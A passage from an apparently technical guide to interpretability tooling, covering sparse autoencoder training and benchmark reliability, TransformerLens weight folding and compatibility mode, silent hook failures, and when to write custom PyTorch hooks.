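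Memory limits how many features an SAE can have, but low-precision arithmetic eases that limit. *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?* (chanind-goodfire) reports fitting an SAE with 1,048,576 features on a single GPU, in tests on one layer each of two small models. The optimiser's running statistics had to stay at higher precision.

Researchers also have to decide whether to store the model's activations on disk. Storing them lets a researcher try many settings without running the model again, but the files are huge. At two bytes per number, the residual stream at one layer of Gemma 2 2B takes 4.6 kilobytes per token, or 2.3 terabytes for 500 million tokens. The trainer in EleutherAI's *Sparsify transformers with SAEs and transcoders* computes activations as it needs them, which uses no storage but makes repeated runs slower. SAELens also does this by default and makes caching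 optional, although EleutherAI presents this as a difference between the two libraries. Caching makes sense for comparing many settings on one layer, but computing activations during training is better for a single run or for SAEs at many layers of a large model.

Training scripts from before July 2025 may need rewriting for SAELens 6.0.0, which piwheels' *sae-lens* dates to 14 July 2025. This version gave each architecture its own settings and separated SAE training from the code specific to language models, so researchers can also train SAEs on other models, such as vision models. It removed many old options and changed some defaults, including JumpReLU's bandwidth, which went from 0.001 to 0.05. An old script that relied on the defaults could therefore run but produce a different SAE. Loading changed less. `SAE.from_pretrained()` now returns only the SAE, but old code that expects three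 values still works with a warning.

### What sharing trained SAEs adds

Other researchers need the trained SAE, not just its training code, to study the same features or check a claim about a particular one. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) cites Paulo and Belrose's finding that SAEs differing only in their random seed share about 30% of their features.

Researchers can use SAEs from public collections. *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* describes an early collection of 12 SAEs with about 25,000 features each. Neuronpedia has pages on more than 64 million Gemma Scope 2 features across ten models.

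Shared SAEs also allow comparisons between designs. Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs in seven architectures, using the dictionary_learning library rather than SAELens, and scored them on eight metrics. They found that better reconstruction at a given sparsity, the usual measure of progress, didn't reliably lead to better results on other metrics. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations slightly worse than some other architectures but did best on five of the eight metrics, mostly those that test whether features isolate concepts.

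One of those metrics measures feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate on some relevant inputs because more specific features activate instead. For example, a feature for words starting with S might be active on 95% of them and miss the rest. An inactive feature therefore doesn't prove that the concept is absent.

Chanin's audit of the benchmark weakens some of these results. Two of the five metrics on which Matryoshka SAEs did best, Spurious Correlation Removal and Targeted Probe Perturbation, measure the effect of deleting the features linked to one concept. With 500 features deleted, both scores fell as the SAEs trained for longer. On artificial data with known features, a perfect SAE scored below 11 of 35 trained ones on Spurious Correlation Removal, even at the metric's standard setting. Chanin advises against using either metric.

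The other metrics were noisier than researchers had assumed. Their rankings agreed moderately when the SAEs were very different (an average correlation of 0.44) but hardly at all when the SAEs were variants of one design (0.08). Some of the disagreement that Karvonen and colleagues found may therefore be noise. The benchmark can help someone choose between broad types of SAE, but a small lead in a single run is weak evidence that one SAE is better than another.

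### Is it still worth learning?

Nanda's advice to learn to use SAEs but not to train them reflects a wider loss of enthusiasm. In September 2025 he described incremental SAE research, including some of his own, as a fad near its end. He meant papers that slightly improve the design or only show that SAEs can be applied to some task. He still recommended SAEs as a tool, especially for researchers who don't know what they are looking for, and supported work on substantially different methods.

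Good evidence supports his view. Chanin's literature review cites studies in which simple classifiers on raw activations beat classifiers on SAE features, and in which prompting steered models better than SAEs did. It also cites a 2026 paper by Korznikov and colleagues, who found that SAEs with random features matched trained ones on several tests.

Unlike Nanda, Chanin argues that SAEs will improve through many small steps once benchmarks are good enough to detect them. Current benchmarks mostly aren't, which for now supports Nanda's advice against working on small improvements. AI may also take over much of this work. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, report that Chanin had Anthropic's model Claude improve SAEs autonomously on a benchmark with known features.

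Researchers still use SAEs. A June post in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) calls them a valuable tool and presents preliminary work on a new variant. This fits Nanda's view that SAEs are one tool among several.

For most people, it's worth spending a day or two learning to load an SAE, check it and ablate a feature. These skills carry over to other libraries because an SAE is only a few matrix operations. Training an SAE makes sense when no public one covers the model or layer being studied and a simple classifier on the raw activations can't answer the research question.

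## Checking results, reproducing them and deciding when to write your own code

Like SAEs, other tools can run without errors on the wrong activations. A library may have rewritten the model's weights, or an update to Hugging Face Transformers may have changed what a layer returns. In both cases the code still produces plausible numbers.

### How weight processing changes an activation

HookedTransformer rewrites a model's weights when it loads them, to make them easier to analyse. The main step involves LayerNorm, which GPT-2 applies whenever part of the model reads from the residual stream. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by the root mean square of the result. It then multiplies each entry by a learned scale g and adds a learned shift c. The next part of the model multiplies LayerNorm's output by its weights w and adds a bias b.

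If n is the vector after the division, the output is

w · (g * n + c) + b = (g * w) · n + (b + c · w)

where * multiplies two vectors entry by entry and · is the dot product. The model therefore gives the same output with weights w′ = g * w, a bias b′ = b + c · w, and a LayerNorm without a scale or shift. The name for this step is folding, and TransformerLens' *Further Comments* has the full derivation.

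Suppose x = (3, 1), g = (2, 0.5), c = (0, 1), w = (1, 1) and b = 0. The mean of x is 2, and subtracting it leaves (1, −1). The root mean square of this is 1, so n is also (1, −1). Before folding, LayerNorm outputs (2, −0.5) + (0, 1) = (2, 0.5), and the final output is 2.5. After folding, w′ also happens to be (2, 0.5) and b′ is 1, so the final output is 2 − 0.5 + 1 = 2.5. The final output is the same, but a researcher who reads the normalised activation sees (2, 0.5) before folding and (1, −1) after, with the sign of the second entry reversed.

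HookedTransformer also centres some weights, which means subtracting their mean, and moves some biases.

| Step | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Centre weights that read from the residual stream | The weights | The output of that part of the model |
| Centre weights that write to the residual stream | The residual stream's mean and length | The model's predictions |
| Centre the unembedding, which turns the final vector into logits | All logits at a position, by the same amount | Probabilities and logit differences |
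| Fold value biases into the attention layer's output bias | Each head's output | The layer's total output |

In the example, centring w′ gives (0.75, −0.75), and the output is still 0.75 + 0.75 + 1 = 2.5 because the entries of n always sum to zero. Value biases can move because a head's attention weights sum to 1, so the bias contributes the same constant wherever the head attends.

Centring would change the behaviour of Llama and many other recent models, because they use RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the mean. RMSNorm turns (3, 1) into about (1.34, 0.45), but if that vector is first centred to (1, −1), RMSNorm leaves it unchanged. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module*, folding an RMSNorm requires turning off both centring and the folding of biases. Centring the unembedding would also change the predictions of models such as Gemma 2, which cap their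 logits with a function that shrinks large values more than small ones. TransformerLens skips that step for such models and logs a warning.

### When to turn on compatibility mode

Earlier versions of TransformerLens processed a model's weights by default, but in version 3, TransformerBridge keeps the raw weights unless the user calls `enable_compatibility_mode()`, which applies the old processing. Someone who updates a notebook by changing only the line that loads the model may therefore get different numbers and no error.

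TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* recommends compatibility mode for the logit lens, direct logit attribution and measuring the residual stream's norm. It recommends raw weights for matching Hugging Face's logits or generated text. The logit lens applies the unembedding to the residual stream at an earlier layer to see what the model would predict from it. Direct logit attribution applies the unembedding to the output of one head or MLP to estimate how much that output adds to a token's logit.

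Code for both methods often leaves out the final LayerNorm's scale and shift, which is safe only after folding. In the example, if w is the vector of unembedding weights for one token, this shortcut gives w · n = 1 − 1 = 0 with raw weights, although the true logit is 2.5. According to TransformerLens, attributions from raw weights are wrong. However, a logit lens that applies the whole final LayerNorm works with either folded or raw weights.

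On a model with LayerNorm, the activation-patching score should also be the same with raw and processed weights, because processing doesn't change logit differences. But setting a head to zero can give different results. With raw weights, this also removes the head's value bias. Folding moves that bias into the layer's output bias, so zeroing the head no longer removes it.

Calling the mode twice on the same model is a mistake, because the second call processes weights that the first has already changed. It's easy to do in a notebook, where people often rerun cells, and TransformerLens raises no exception. The mode can't restore the raw weights, so the user has to reload the model.

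TransformerLens's documentation is inconsistent about when old hook names such as `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre` work. According to the compatibility mode page, they work only after the mode is turned on, but the migration guide describes them as working from the start. The June 2026 code matches the migration guide. TransformerLens registers the old names when it builds the bridge, and both `run_with_cache` and `run_with_hooks` accept them with the mode off.

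A more serious problem with the same code is that `run_with_hooks` skips a hook without warning if the name it receives doesn't exist. A patching run with a misspelled name returns the ordinary corrupted logits and a score of 0, which looks like evidence that the activation doesn't matter. Some names are also missing from certain models. For example, DeepSeek V3 and R1 lack the separate hooks for the inputs to queries, keys and values because they store keys and values in compressed form.

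### Errors from the software underneath

Version 4.54 of Hugging Face Transformers caused a similar silent failure by making Llama and Qwen layers return a tensor instead of a tuple. Dumas reports that nnterp caught it on the first day because it tests every model as it loads. It checks that activations have the expected shapes, that attention probabilities sum to 1, that edits affect the output, and that skipping layers doesn't let information flow backwards.

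The shape test matters most here because the affected code was reading arrays with a missing dimension. Checking only that an edit changes something could have missed the bug, since the edit still worked on the first prompt. Dumas describes the tests as sanity checks that can miss subtle bugs.

Mixture-of-experts models are unusually sensitive to small numerical differences. For each token, a router scores several subnetworks, called experts, and uses only the top few. If two experts score 0.501 and 0.499, a tiny rounding error can change which one is used. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports that in tests of Mixtral at half precision, the standard deviation of the absolute logit error was about 0.002. That's small beside a logit difference of several units, but the standard deviation can be this small even if a few tokens have much larger errors. *Special Cases* suggests leaving the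 weights unprocessed or using higher precision.

### A checklist

This code compares a TransformerBridge model with the Hugging Face original, then tests whether an edit affects both prompts in a batch:

```python
import torch
from transformers import AutoModelForCausalLM
from transformer_lens.model_bridge import TransformerBridge

name = "openai-community/gpt2"
bridge = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers(name, device="cpu")
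hf = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(
    name, attn_implementation="eager").float().eval()

tokens = bridge.to_tokens(["The cat sat on the", "A dog ran to the"])

def zero(resid, hook):
    return torch.zeros_like(resid)

with torch.no_grad():
    normal = bridge(tokens)
    gap = (normal - hf(tokens).logits).abs().max()
    edited = bridge.run_with_hooks(
        tokens, fwd_hooks=[("blocks.5.hook_in", zero)])

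print(gap, (edited - normal).abs().amax(dim=(1, 2)))
```

The gap should be close to zero, and the other two numbers, one for each prompt, should be clearly above it. The `"eager"` setting matters because TransformerBridge always uses this slower way of computing attention, which gives hooks access to the attention pattern. According to TransformerLens, a comparison with Hugging Face's default method should show differences of about 0.001 even at full precision.

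Before relying on a result, a researcher should:

- compare the logits with the original model's, using the same tokens, precision and attention method
- test that each type of edit changes the output for every prompt in a batch
- save the log probabilities before turning on compatibility mode and check that they are the same afterwards
- pin the versions of PyTorch, Transformers and the interpretability library, and the revision of the model
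- record whether the weights were raw or processed, and which processing steps were on

If the log probabilities do change, reloading the model and enabling compatibility mode with `no_processing=True` helps to find the cause. This setting leaves the weights raw, so a discrepancy that disappears must come from the processing. Pinning versions matters because the software changes quickly. Transformers had reached version 5.22.2 by 6 November 2026, according to Releasebot's *Hugging Face Release Notes* (2026).

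### What a replication had to repair

Shared libraries should make published results easier to reproduce. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, using a 2024 study by Ortu and colleagues that had relied on TransformerLens. Ortu and colleagues studied prompts that contradict a fact, such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can either recall Apple or copy Google, and they concluded that a few attention heads largely determine which it does.

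TransformerLens provided the models, the logit lens and the attribution of logits to individual heads. The replication team could therefore apply the same methods to GPT-2 Small, Pythia 6.9B and the newer Llama 3.1 8B.

The remaining code was spread over several branches, and many scripts needed substantial changes. Some contained errors that made the results differ from the paper's. The team also rewrote the plotting scripts, which were in another programming language. A bigger problem was that GPT-2 Small's top prediction was correct for only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts in its dataset, although Ortu and colleagues had said they kept only prompts whose facts the model knew. For Pythia, the figure was 9,137. The team built new datasets. The final results took 57 hours on an H100, and tests and failed runs took another 40.5.

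The main findings held for GPT-2 Small and Pythia. In GPT-2 Small, multiplying two heads' attention to the false answer by five raised the share of factual answers from 5% to 46%, but this worked well only for a few topics. Most of those prompts were about products whose names contain the company's name, such as the Nintendo DS Lite, so the prompt already contained the answer. Rephrasing the second half of the prompt as a question raised the share to 50% without changing any heads.

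Similar changes to the most influential heads in Llama raised its share of factual answers only from 15% to 22%. Dotsinski and colleagues couldn't tell whether factual answers depend on more heads in Llama or whether the logit lens fails to find the right ones.

TransformerLens made it easier to discover that the original result doesn't carry over well to a newer model. It couldn't prevent the faulty filtering or the scattered scripts, and fixing those took much of the work.

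### What Murano adds

*MURANO* (Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues, August 2026) presents a framework for the code that connects different libraries. Murano runs an experiment as an ordered list of steps, such as recording activations, patching them and scoring the output. Each step declares which results it needs and which it produces, and Murano checks that the inputs exist and have the declared type before running it. It also has a standard notation for locations, in which `L5.self_attn.h3.Q@p-1` means the query of head 3 in layer 5 at the last position. Murano uses nnterp and nnsight to access models and SAELens for SAEs.

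A single pipeline could have saved Dotsinski and colleagues some searching through branches. But it wouldn't have caught the dataset error, because a batch of prompts has the right type whether or not the model can answer them correctly.

Murano can shorten code. Patching every head in GPT-2 Small took 17 statements in one experiment, compared with 35 in nnsight. Bayat Makou and colleagues say that such counts don't measure reproducibility, and that their case studies don't directly evaluate it either. They partly reproduced two earlier papers. For the John and Mary task, their patching experiment found the same five important heads as the original study, but another reported effect appeared in only two of the three heads tested. In a study of how LLaMA-2-13B represents truth, the effects of two interventions were within 0.03 of the original values, but the accuracy of some linear probes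 differed by up to 10.5 percentage points.

### When many studies share a bug

By 2025, more than 500 public code repositories depended on TransformerLens, according to a comment on the funding site Manifund. An error in the library can affect all of them. Version 2.2.0 "greatly improves model accuracy across the board", according to Safety CLI's copy of the changelog. This implies that many models were less accurate in earlier versions. Version 2.15.1 fixed the encoding of token positions in LLaMA models (TransformerLens' *Releases*). A replication that uses the same faulty version as the original will reproduce the error along with the result.

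Unusual models are at particular risk. A comment under *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning for an hour* includes code for loading the modified model into HookedTransformer. The code must reset a constant in each LayerNorm because TransformerLens overwrites it on loading. Without the reset, the library could restore the normalization that the model was fine-tuned to work without.

Repeating the most important result with different software is a better precaution against bugs than writing private code. Private code isn't safer, because fewer people look for its bugs, and fixing them helps nobody else. TransformerBridge and nnsight both run Hugging Face's implementation of the model, so agreement between them helps to rule out a mistake in the hooks but not an error in that implementation. HookedTransformer has a separate implementation, which makes it useful for detecting such an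 error while it remains available.

### How hard is it to leave?

According to Larson, the next major version of TransformerLens may remove the old hook names along with HookedTransformer. Teaching material that uses the old interface, such as some of ARENA's exercises, will need updating or an older version of the library. TransformerLens's quick-start example still loads `gpt2`, a short model name that the migration guide lists as deprecated. The guide is also out of date in places. It lists `n_devices`, which splits a model across GPUs, as removed, but the June 2026 code accepts it again, so TransformerLens 3 is now an option for models that need several local GPUs.

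The project also depends on a few people and on short-term funding. Nanda no longer maintains the library, and Larson took over from Meyer as the main maintainer in February 2026. In 2025 Meyer asked for $10,000 on Manifund for two months of work on what became TransformerBridge. Nanda funded those two months, and later donations paid for full-time development until the end of the year.

A library's influence on the questions people ask is harder to measure. TransformerLens makes attention heads easy to study, so researchers may look for explanations based on heads even when a model's computation isn't organized that way. The unclear Llama result above could be an example. Nanda now considers research that only identifies a circuit of heads and layers to be a past fad, partly because those parts rarely had a single clear meaning.

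Moving to the new version takes little work. Existing code should keep working throughout version 3, and Larson treats any failure as a bug. Many notebooks need only a new import, a new loading line and a call to turn on compatibility mode. For a finished paper, it's better to keep the old pinned versions, because migrating could change the numbers. A project that will continue for years should move now and use the new hook names.

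### When to write your own hooks

Plain PyTorch needs little code for a simple experiment. This is the earlier John and Mary patch at layer 5, using `hf` and `bridge` from the checklist and the same `clean` and `corrupted` prompts:

```python
def patch(module, args):
    resid = args[0].clone()
    resid[:, -7] = clean_resid
    return (resid, *args[1:])

with torch.no_grad():
    states = hf(bridge.to_tokens(clean),
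                output_hidden_states=True).hidden_states
    clean_resid = states[5][:, -7]
    handle = hf.transformer.h[5].register_forward_pre_hook(patch)
    try:
        logits = hf(bridge.to_tokens(corrupted)).logits
    finally:
        handle.remove()
```

The `finally` line removes the hook even if the run crashes. The logits should closely match those from TransformerLens and nnsight, so you can also use the code to check either library.

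Custom code makes sense when:

- the experiment reads or edits one or two activations in a single model
- the library doesn't expose the value, such as the router's scores in a mixture-of-experts model, which nnterp doesn't yet offer
- the hooks have to run inside a training job or a fast inference system, where slower attention would be costly
- an important result needs an independent check

A library is usually better for experiments on many models or many kinds of activation, and for code that other people will reuse. Someone whose own hooks are turning into a system of standard names, caching and clean-up is rebuilding TransformerLens and should probably switch to it.

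### Do coding agents change the answer?

AI agents can write hook code in minutes, so saving typing is now a weaker reason to use a library. Agents may also reduce the work of maintaining libraries. In April 2026 Larson was building a tool that uses Claude to draft architecture adapters, and hoped eventually to automate the work. No 2026 study seems to have compared the errors agents make with and without an interpretability library.

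The case for reusing a library now depends more on testing. When an agent writes custom code, nobody else has used it or shown that its results match the original model's, so the researcher has to establish that it works. An agent that uses a library can still misspell a hook name or choose the wrong weight settings, but the researcher has less new code to check.

In September 2025, Nanda recommended that researchers re-implement key experiments by hand before publishing if AI wrote most of the code. Agents have improved since then, but the advice is still worth following for the one or two results a paper depends on, because an agent checking its own code may repeat its original misunderstanding. For a patching experiment, this could mean writing a dozen lines like those above and running them on a few prompts.
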